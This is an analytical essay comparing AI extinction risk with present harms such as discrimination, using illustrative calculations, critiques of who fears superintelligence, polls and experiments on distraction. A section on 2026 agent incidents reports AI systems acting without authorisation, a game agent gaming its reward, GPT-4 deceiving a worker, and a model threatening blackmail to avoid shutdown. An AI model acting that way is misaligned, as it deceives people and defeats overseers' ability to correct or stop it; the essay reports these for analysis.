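Extinction would affect everyone, while discrimination by AI affects some people and usually doesn't kill them. This argument for putting extinction first depends less on philosophy than any of the others. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists it among several replies to people who call existential risk a distraction.

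Extinction would also be permanent. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the danger to the unpredictability and potential irreversibility of deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Companies have mostly dealt with biased products by releasing them, hearing complaints and fixing them. This is bad for the people the first version harms, and it would be impossible after extinction. Some present harms are permanent for the victim, such as a death or ten years in prison, but other people can still learn from the case and stop it from happening again.

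Neglect is harder to judge. The forum post argues that we already have laws for current harms but few regulations for extinction-level threats. Counting laws is a crude measure of effort, though, because a law against discrimination may do little if victims can't find out how the software assessed them. A problem can also be neglected because it doesn't deserve much attention. Richards and colleagues consider it sensible that governments spend relatively little on asteroid defence because a strike is improbable.

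Jecker and colleagues think that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks, so it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about them. They add that most discussions of existential risk from AI leave these other threats out, though the one-sentence statement of May 2023 names pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right, governments should probably do more about nuclear weapons, but that doesn't make AI safe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) calls safe superintelligence a possible "meta-solution" to the other existential threats. That would make success more valuable, but it could equally encourage people to hurry.

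Developing AI quickly has some appeal because people could benefit sooner. Jecker and colleagues mention halicin and abaucin, two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help, and worry that slowing AI would deprive people of such benefits. Russell replies to people who raise AI's benefits that there won't be any if developers fail to control the risks. He cites nuclear power, which several countries abandoned or planned to abandon after accidents. His argument works best against people who would ignore the risks altogether, but it doesn't establish how long a pause would be justified if a patient needs an antibiotic next year.

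Counting future people raises the stakes further. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that neglecting humanity's future favours a tiny minority over the overwhelming majority who are yet to be born. They object that if AI eliminates humanity, the people who are never born as a result are not wronged. Philosophers disagree about this, but the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the answer, because killing the 8.3 billion people alive now would wrong them. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes using it in public debate. He finds it roundabout when "all of us, and our loved ones" could die within years.

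### A comparison with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the world's population. Suppose a form of discrimination costs each of a million people 0.01 life-years a year, or about three and a half days, through worse medical care and lost income. A programme cuts that harm by 5% for ten years. It saves:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 5,000 life-years

Suppose also that human extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 8.3 billion people alive, or 332 billion life-years in total. A safety programme of equal cost then matches the benefit of the fairness programme if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1.5 in 100 million (5,000 ÷ 332 billion).

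The comparison changes if a life-year for a disadvantaged person counts ten times as much. If that weight applies only to the fairness programme, the programme is worth 50,000 weighted life-years and the break-even figure rises to 1.5 in 10 million. But extinction would also kill many disadvantaged people. If a billion of them get the same weight, extinction would destroy 692 billion weighted life-years, and the break-even figure falls by about half.

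| Assumption | Value of the fairness programme (life-years) | Cost of extinction (life-years) | Break-even cut in probability, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 5,000 | 332 billion | 1.5 |
| Tenfold weight in the fairness programme only | 50,000 | 332 billion | 15 |
| Tenfold weight for a billion disadvantaged people in both | 50,000 | 692 billion | 7.2 |
| Equal weights, plus 100 future generations of the same size living 80 years each | 5,000 | 66.7 trillion | 0.0075 |

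If the fairness programme helped a hundred million people and the harm to each were ten times as large, it would save five million life-years. To match that, the safety programme would still have to cut the probability of extinction by only 1.5 in 100,000.

The total risk of extinction matters less to this comparison than one might expect. To break even with the original fairness programme, the safety programme has to reduce that risk by 1.5 in 100 million. If the total risk is 5%, this means removing only about three ten-millionths of it. If the total risk is 0.005%, it means removing three ten-thousandths. But if the total risk is one in 100 million, even removing all of it would not be enough. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can therefore accept this calculation and still rank discrimination first.

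The calculation measures the harm of a wrongful arrest only by the time the person loses, which leaves out the humiliation and the injustice. It also compares extinction with discrimination in general, so the result would apply to a diversity programme only if the programme cut the harm from discrimination by 5%. Treating job applicants fairly could count as a further benefit of the programme.

### Why critics distrust such sums

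Nobody can measure a change of 1.5 in 100 million in the chance of extinction. If the risk were 5%, an observer would need hundreds of trillions of copies of the world to detect whether the programme had made that much difference, and there is only one world. An advocate can therefore claim a large enough effect on extinction risk for almost any programme with little risk of being proved wrong, whereas the people who run a fairness programme have to face an audit of what they achieved.

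Richards and colleagues compare arguments like these to Pascal's wager, in which the risk of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. They object that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation settles the debate without any discussion of the odds. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison above, because 332 billion is finite and a small enough probability would reverse the result, but a huge outcome can still, as they worry, make people careless about the probability.

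The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar complaint about precision. He said that someone who wants to reduce existential risk would have to distinguish a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability, which nobody can do. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that this would matter only if the chance of doing useful safety research were extremely small, and that Matthews hadn't shown it to be even below one in a hundred.

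That reply is partly right, but the chance of preventing extinction is much smaller than the one-in-a-hundred chance of producing useful research, because most useful research won't prevent extinction. It is better to estimate a programme's effect from that of the whole field. Suppose 10,000 programmes of this size would together remove a tenth of a 5% risk. Each would then lower the probability of extinction by 5 in 10 million on average, which is above the break-even figure even with the tenfold weight for the disadvantaged. This method avoids measuring a tiny probability directly, but it relies on a guess that 10,000 programmes would remove a tenth of the risk.

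Uncertainty about whether a safety programme would lower or raise the risk is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the size of its effect. The programme might train researchers who then join a company and help it build dangerous systems sooner, or it might give politicians false confidence that the danger is under control. Suppose it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 2 in 100 million, just enough to rank above the original fairness programme. If the chances are 50.1% and 49.9%, the expected reduction falls to 0.2 in 100 million and the fairness programme ranks higher. Few people could credibly say which pair of probabilities is right.

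Fairness programmes can also backfire, for example if a badly designed audit hides discrimination, but the people who run them can usually find out and stop. The calculations are a strong reason to look for safety work that has a clear mechanism and probably reduces the risk, but a poor reason to prefer a project just because it mentions extinction.

### Timing

The make-up of a research field changes slowly. At the 2020 to 2025 rate of change, women would make up half of the full professors in American and Canadian computing departments in about 2062. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not finish until 2031, and would probably need several more years to gain much influence.

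Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution, run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. Häggström describes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra whose median estimate was about 2050. By 2024, he found, people at and around the leading companies increasingly expected extreme events within ten years. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports an industry consensus that AI will match human intelligence by 2030 or sooner. It also cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve that.

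The Brookings article recommends dealing with more urgent harms first because there is "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. It based this partly on its judgment that the AI agents of July 2025 were nowhere near able to do AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Agents have improved so much since then that their earlier limitations are no longer a good reason for waiting, although superintelligence could still be decades away.

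If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a recruitment programme that starts today will have almost no effect on who builds it. The argument that diversity shapes every later decision would then be much weaker, though the case against unfair hiring would not change. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, today's students could be running the laboratories. Russell's asteroid argument even supports starting early on diversity, because changing who works in the field takes so long. Inclusion can change faster than headcount, since a company could give existing staff or outside communities a say over a release within months.

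If advanced AI arrives soon, some safety work will also come too late. A 20-year research project is no use if advanced AI is five years away, and new safety researchers take as long to train as other researchers. Short timelines therefore favour measures that work quickly, such as testing before release, over recruitment and long-term theory.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running programs or using websites) took actions that nobody had authorised. According to Gulf News, some researchers fear that models that act without permission, coordinate with one another or evade oversight could cause extinction. The incidents make one part of the case for catastrophic risk less speculative, since they show that developers can't reliably keep their agents within the limits they set.

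Brookings describes earlier signs of the same problem. An agent in a computer racing game learned to collect points by going in circles and never finished the race. In a test, GPT-4 had to hire a person to get past a check for robots, and it pretended to be visually impaired so that the worker would help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. Nobody had asked the models to deceive or blackmail anyone, but they did so in pursuing tasks that people had given them.

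Incidents like these are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent may exceed its instructions because they were vague or because its training rewarded results, without having a lasting goal of its own. It also needs far less ability to break a rule than to resist everyone who tries to stop it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster but would leave nearly everyone alive, and some experts told Gulf News that the scenario was far-fetched.

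A count of incidents doesn't give a probability of extinction, because their weight as evidence depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unauthorised actions by AI agents had a 90% chance of occurring by now in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance otherwise. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should then raise it to about 14%. If the chances were 90% and 10%, the estimate would rise to 50%. People who have always expected agents to be clumsy and unreliable will choose figures closer to the first pair, so they can accept that the incidents happened without changing their minds much.

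The incidents fit some catastrophe scenarios better than others. Häggström discusses a system that hides its goals until it is strong enough to win. Agents caught breaking rules evidently didn't hide their behavior well, so they provide a warning that such a system wouldn't. Richards and colleagues also expected warning signs, but most of theirs involved automated factories, power plants and weapons. An agent could misbehave on a computer network without producing any of those signs.

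The main effect on the ranking may be that safety work becomes more tractable. Researchers can now study actual failures and test whether a new safeguard prevents them, which makes it easier to tell whether a safety programme is helping. For this kind of work, that partly answers the critics' complaint about direction. But companies also have a commercial reason to fix agents that ignore instructions, so an extra dollar may do less good on this problem than on dangers that customers never notice.

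## Whether fear of superintelligence reflects who holds it

Kate Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction in a 2016 article, writing that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". She suggested that the biggest threat for them is perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already face bias have threats to deal with now. Boing Boing quotes the passage. In a tweet that the account pennmkse shared, Crawford said the article was about race, gender and "why billionaires fear" such a predator. Most affluent white men are not billionaires, so it matters which group she meant.

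Crawford's sentence combines an observation about who gets heard with a guess about why those people are afraid. Other writers have turned the guess into a full explanation, which is claim C. There is little evidence that white men fear AI more than other people, and research on other hazards suggests that they usually fear those hazards less. Crawford may well have been right about who gets heard, which is a separate question.

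### Intelligence and the right to rule

Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces fear of superintelligence to a long history of using intelligence to justify power. Aristotle held that some people are born to rule and others to serve, and that rulers have a greater capacity for reason. He thought men had more of this capacity than women, and people who work with their minds more than people who work with their hands. From the seventeenth century, Europeans revived the argument to justify their colonies. In 1869 Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics" for the breeding of better humans, set out to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success.

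American psychologists then turned a French test for identifying children who needed special education into a way of ranking everyone. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the test results of First World War recruits to place "Nordic" people above Black Americans. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Someone raised to believe that the cleverest are natural masters may expect a cleverer machine to become the master of humans. Cave thinks this helps to explain why Western audiences have enjoyed stories about robot uprisings since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1921. In his view, white men have the most to lose, because they have long justified their privileges by claiming superior intelligence. They would have to hand those privileges to the machine or give up the justification. Cave suggests that other people may be less concerned because supposedly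 superior beings already oppress them.

Cave uses the same history to explain who works in the field. He cites research showing that academic disciplines that prize raw brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and Black Americans. If reverence for intelligence causes both the fear and the homogeneity, the two would occur together even if neither caused the other. Hiring more women would then do little to change the fear unless people also came to think differently about intelligence.

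Cave presents these links as hypotheses and has no data on who is afraid of machines. His theory could explain why a person expects a clever machine to enslave humans. It is less helpful in explaining fear of Critch and Krueger's scenario, in which a technology changes the Earth until people can no longer live on it. The technology could do this without seeking power or being cleverer than anyone, so a person could worry about it without believing that the clever should rule.

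The history could just as easily make oppressed people more afraid. Cave quotes a historian on how Victorians excused the destruction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians by claiming they had added nothing to science or the arts. People whose ancestors faced more technologically powerful newcomers who looked down on them may find an AI catastrophe easier to imagine than the newcomers' descendants do. Since the same history supports opposite predictions, we can't use it to determine who is more afraid.

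### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, put more weight on ideology. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought that they believe drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people radically, and extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass humans. Cosmists hope to colonise and re-engineer space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good, and longtermists try to improve the far future.

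In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says eugenicists developed it in the early twentieth century. They wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children, and then imagined creating a species superior to humans. Genetic engineering later offered a way to change individuals directly, and the modern transhumanist movement emerged around 1990. Torres also says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a controversial 1994 book on intelligence and class.

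DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* claims that racism, sexism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It argues that this results in systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people want to build AGI, and their account explains less well why people fear it. Torres divides the followers of these ideas into accelerationists and "doomers". Both hope for much the same future of digital immortality and space colonies, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Their shared ideology can't explain that disagreement. It may explain why both groups expect superintelligence at all, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they picked up that expectation from one another rather than from evidence.

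In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym captures some shared assumptions. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, but both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything that matters in politics.

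Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. In a simplified guide to the paper by Gebru and Torres, Globaia similarly notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views described.

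Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes a little too far, because someone who counts future generations will give extinction more weight than someone who doesn't, even if both think it equally likely. But no one can learn from philosophy whether a superintelligence would be controllable.

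A person can reject the bundle and still fear extinction, as Torres does. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. Bristow and colleagues report a more general reply, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever other opinions the people who first studied it held.

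### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Critics of existential risk seldom state the argument from origins in full. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the media sometimes cover such criticism extensively, but that hardly any scholars have developed it rigorously. One reasonable version of claim C goes like this:

1. Most of the prominent people who fear superintelligence are affluent white men.
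2. People in that position would fear superintelligence whether or not it was dangerous.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
4. So the fear these prominent people express is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

Some people go further and conclude that superintelligence isn't dangerous. This is the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake that seized its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure, even though a daydream is a poor source of chemistry.

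The four steps avoid this mistake because they end with a claim about evidence. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the room may still be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no reason to think so. Similarly, a person who learns that a warning would have come whether or not it was true should return to what they believed before hearing it.

Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then learns that prominent researchers are afraid. If researchers had an 80% chance of being afraid in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 17%. If their background alone gave them an 80% chance of being afraid in either world, the estimate should stay at 5%. If background were only part of the cause, and the chances were 80% in a dangerous world and 50% in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 8%. None of these results is below 5%, so even showing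 that the fear comes entirely from researchers' background would only remove a reason to raise the estimate, not give a reason to lower it.

This matters more to people who rely more on others' judgement. Someone who has studied the case for existential risk can assess Häggström's claims about machines and their goals directly, so the gender of their proposer is irrelevant. Most people can't do that, and they worry partly because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do. They would have good reason to worry less if steps 1 to 3 were all true.

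Judging only the arguments doesn't entirely remove the problem, even for an expert. A group that fears superintelligence will spend years improving the arguments for that fear and may spend less effort looking for objections. The shortage of rigorous scholarship on the other side could therefore mean that the objections are weak, or that few people with the time and training have tried to strengthen them.

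Critics also question the motives of people who warn about superintelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* discusses the charge that people such as Elon Musk raise the alarm to win a technical race or to sell products, and answers that, two years before anyone made the accusation, Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial. The gift is some evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can also hope to profit. The survey also dismisses, as an attack on character, the charge that AI safety is a plot by America's financial elite. That is fair if the question is whether the danger is real, but people's interests are relevant when they ask the public to trust them.

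### The same belief with different priorities

A milder version of claim C is that privilege affects what people care about most. This version leaves open whether they are right about the danger. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that elites worry about extinction because AI probably won't hurt them until it has hurt everyone else. Rumman Chowdhury's remark about "Doomers" and structural inequality is another example.

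Suppose a rich man and a poor woman both think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, and each would lose 40 years of life, so each has an expected loss of two years from extinction. She also expects to lose three years to poverty and discrimination, while he expects to lose 0.1 years to them. Extinction then makes up 95% of his expected loss from these dangers and 40% of hers. He will naturally talk about extinction more than she does, although they think it equally likely and would lose the same amount from it.

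If so, his background has distorted his priorities only if he is setting them for other people too. A government that listened only to him would neglect most of her problems, but it might do too little about a danger to them both if it listened only to her.

### Standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed standpoint theory, which holds that social position affects what people know, and that people with little power often notice things that powerful people miss. For example, a cleaner has to learn how her employer lives to keep her job, and she also knows how cleaners live, while her employer may know only his own life. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, from whom Cave takes the idea of a "matrix of domination", is one of the theory's best-known proponents.

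In standpoint theory, people reach a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them, so standpoint theorists don't usually claim that an oppressed person is automatically right. A woman who is turned down for a job because of biased software may think she interviewed badly until she meets ten other women who had the same problem.

The theory makes most sense where people have relevant experience, such as when face-recognition software fails on their own faces. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so a physicist from a poor family has no obvious advantage or disadvantage compared with one from a rich family in judging whether such a system would resist being switched off.

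Other parts of the case for existential risk concern how people and institutions behave, such as whether a company would listen to an employee who found a dangerous fault, or whether a government would protect people who had no money or votes to offer it. People whom institutions have ignored may answer such questions better than those whom institutions have always treated well, and their answers could easily make a catastrophe seem more likely. For example, someone who has watched a company overrule its own ethics researchers has a reason to doubt that it would stop a profitable release because its safety researchers objected.

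### Explaining why people don't worry

A lack of fear can also have causes that cast doubt on it. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist, David Krueger asks why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger. He had once assumed they must have good reasons, but after ten years in the field he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

Krueger writes that by 2012, AI had gone through several cycles of excitement and disappointment. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in building human-level AI, and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments. He also thinks that many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making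 them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of killing everyone; anyone tempted to do so has a motive to believe there is no risk.

Krueger's argument has the same structure as claim C, but it is about researchers who would be unconcerned whether or not the danger was real. It also has the same weaknesses, since he relies on his own impressions of the field, and a poor reason for being calm doesn't make the danger real. If both explanations are right, neither one group's fear nor the other's calm is much evidence about the danger, and people have to judge it from the arguments.

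Gebru's recollections partly support him. She told Truthdig that when Musk compared AI to summoning a devil, many people in the field laughed at him. By the time of the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5% or more. Those who answered may not be typical, but the field seems to take the danger much more seriously than it did. Women's share of AI authors has barely changed since 2010, so it can't explain this shift. The rapid improvement of AI systems is a more likely cause.

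Critics of Gebru and Torres have tried the same approach. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Gebru and Torres's arguments about technological millenarianism echo Christian and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. That may be true, but it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres any more than pointing to eugenics refutes Yudkowsky. Brennan's reply to Torres appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, but readers should likewise judge it by whether it describes Torres's views correctly.

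Some people who dismiss the danger argue about the danger itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Andreessen's case into premises. He holds that claims about AI destroying humanity can't be tested. He also holds that they are contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to be derailed by a bug or by blindly following rules. The merit of these objections doesn't depend on his wealth. The first is serious, but the second is weaker because a machine could be very good at achieving a goal and still have the wrong goal.

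### Who worries

Surveys could test step 2 of the argument. If being wealthy, white and male makes people fear superintelligence, affluent white men should fear it more than other people who know about as much about AI. The available surveys don't make that comparison, but some come close enough to be useful.

The newest figure for extinction comes from the American magazine The Argument, which polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The magazine offers the full breakdown by group only to paying readers. But if affluent white men are a tenth of registered voters, they could account for at most 10 of the 27 percentage points, even if all of them thought extinction likely. At least 63% of the people who thought so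 would then belong to other groups.

Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Some of them may not really believe the answer they gave the pollster. Others may believe it but have more immediate problems, like the poor woman in the example above. The prominent people who talk about extinction are therefore unusual in making it a priority, but many other Americans at least say they expect it.

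Working in technology seems to make little difference to whether people fear that a technology will end the human race. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy* found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this, compared with 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. Party made a bigger difference, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. The question covered any technology, so some respondents were probably thinking of nuclear weapons. In another YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of respondents chose nuclear war as one of up to three likely causes of human extinction.

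Gender mattered less than politics in a poll on a related subject. CBS News (2026) asked American adults in May whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers. Among men, 77% said yes, compared with 79% of women, 86% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. The question measures suspicion of companies' plans for workers, which people can have without fearing superintelligence.

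Experts provide a better test, because they know more about the subject. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and AI experts in 2024 and found that male experts were more optimistic about AI than female experts. It also found that men were more excited than women about the growing use of AI in daily life, among both experts and the public. This is the opposite of what one would expect if being a man in AI made people afraid of it. But a person can be excited about AI in daily life and still fear extinction, as with Sam Altman, who sells AI to the public and signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

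The difference between men and women fits a pattern that researchers call the white male effect. Since the 1990s, American surveys have repeatedly shown that white men rate many other hazards, such as nuclear power and pollution, as less risky than white women and people of other races do. Much of the effect came from a minority of white men who saw very little risk in almost anything. They tended to be richer, better educated and more trusting of the authorities than other people.

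One explanation is that white men have more control over dangerous technologies and get more of the benefits. Another is that people play down dangers when admitting them would threaten their status or way of life. If either is right, affluent white men should worry less about AI than other people do. Both explanations fit Andreessen better than they fit Yudkowsky.

The white male effect doesn't refute claim C, because AI could be an exception. Cave's theory is about threats to people's claim to be the most intelligent beings on Earth, and pollution doesn't threaten that claim. The effect is also an average over millions of people, while the people who study catastrophic risk from AI are a small, unusual group. But anyone who says privilege makes white men overestimate the danger from AI has to explain why it seems to make them underestimate so many other dangers.

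### Who is heard

Crawford wrote about the loudest voices, and a group can dominate a debate without being more worried than anyone else. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are affluent white men, and that 27% of these men and 27% of everyone else expect extinction. Then 27 affluent white men and 243 other people are worried. If journalists quote nine of those men and three of the others, affluent white men will make up 75% of the worried people quoted but only 10% of all the worried people.

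If the same journalists quoted unworried people at those rates, about 24 of the 32 they quoted would also be affluent white men. Counting the people who appear in articles about extinction therefore can't show that the fear belongs to one group. A fair test would compare them with the people, such as Andreessen, who appear in articles dismissing that fear.

Journalists can easily find other people who are worried. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has joined Hinton and Bengio in warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of transformative AI Häggström discusses, has argued that ordinary training methods could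 lead to an AI takeover. Katja Grace, who helped lead the AI Impacts survey, has argued for slowing AI down.

These six people refute the idea that only white men have this fear, but they don't show how common it is among women or researchers in China. Most of the six also hold senior posts at famous universities or work in the same Californian circles as the men Crawford had in mind, so they are better evidence against an explanation based on race or gender than against one based on class or professional culture.

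## Whether the two concerns compete for attention and money

According to the distraction argument, concern about existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Experiments on the public in the United States and Britain found no consistent such effect. There is less evidence about editors, legislators and funders, who have much more influence over where attention and money go. Many American institutions have dropped their diversity programmes since 2025, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to have been a cause.

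### What the argument requires

*Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues explain how such talk might distract people. Individuals and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a popular subject tends to become more popular.

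Limited attention doesn't prove the argument, because extinction could be taking attention from something else. Let T be the total amount of attention or money, E the amount that goes to existential risk, and O the amount that goes to everything except the two concerns. Present harms then receive:

P = T − E − O

Suppose funding for work on existential risk rises by 10 units. If total funding and funding for other uses stay the same, funding for work on present harms falls by 10, and the distraction argument is right. If fear of extinction brings in 10 units of new money, the total rises too and funding for present harms doesn't change. If the total is fixed but 4 of the 10 units come from other uses, funding for present harms falls by 6. The distraction argument therefore holds only if the total grows by less than the increase for existential risk, and at least part of the difference is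 taken from present harms.

Most AI research deals with neither safety nor ethics. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 6,442, about 6%, that dealt with either. AI safety can therefore gain researchers without taking them from AI ethics, for example when a student takes up safety who would otherwise have tried to make chatbots faster.

Shares of attention can also mislead. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on AI a month, 20 of them about discrimination. Then extinction from AI becomes news, and they publish 300 articles a month, 40 of them about discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 20% to 13%, but the number of articles about it has doubled. Whether it has lost coverage depends on how many articles editors would have published about it if extinction had not become news, which nobody can observe.

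Even if existential risk were shown to draw money or attention away from AI's present harms, diversity programmes might not be affected. A newspaper can replace a story about biased software with one about extinction without reducing scholarship funding. And such a shift is bad only if the money or attention did more good where it was, which depends on the moral ranking of the two problems.

### Companies and politicians

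*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the argument from four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet.

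A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported but accepts that some distraction is possible. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he is not neutral in this dispute.

The paper's reply about investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, since it caused both investors' enthusiasm and other people's fear.

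The reply about executives is weaker. The paper points out that industry leaders have long dominated policy debates, and that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the risks of their products. But critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad think AI companies use a remote danger to look responsible while neglecting nearer ones, and tobacco companies had no remote danger to use in this way. The paper's better point is that the strategy could easily backfire, since frightened voters may demand more regulation of today's products too.

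The paper's main evidence on legislation comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These examples show that politicians still addressed present harms, though they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

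California's record has since become more mixed. In 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have restricted automated decisions about workers. The veto is weak evidence that catastrophic risk drew attention away from other harms, because he objected that the bill's requirements were too broad, and he also signed the chatbot law.

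The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the other covered effects on society such as unfairness. The paper argues that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That may explain the agenda, but the summit's time was limited and discrimination got little of it. However, the government might not have held a summit if it hadn't been worried about extreme risks, in which case the focus on those risks took no time away from discrimination.

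### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

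One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

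The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi didn't use every measure in every study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
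| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and they may have slightly increased concern about immediate harm too. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the only significant effects in the table were both increases in the first row and the 0.18 increase in Study 1.

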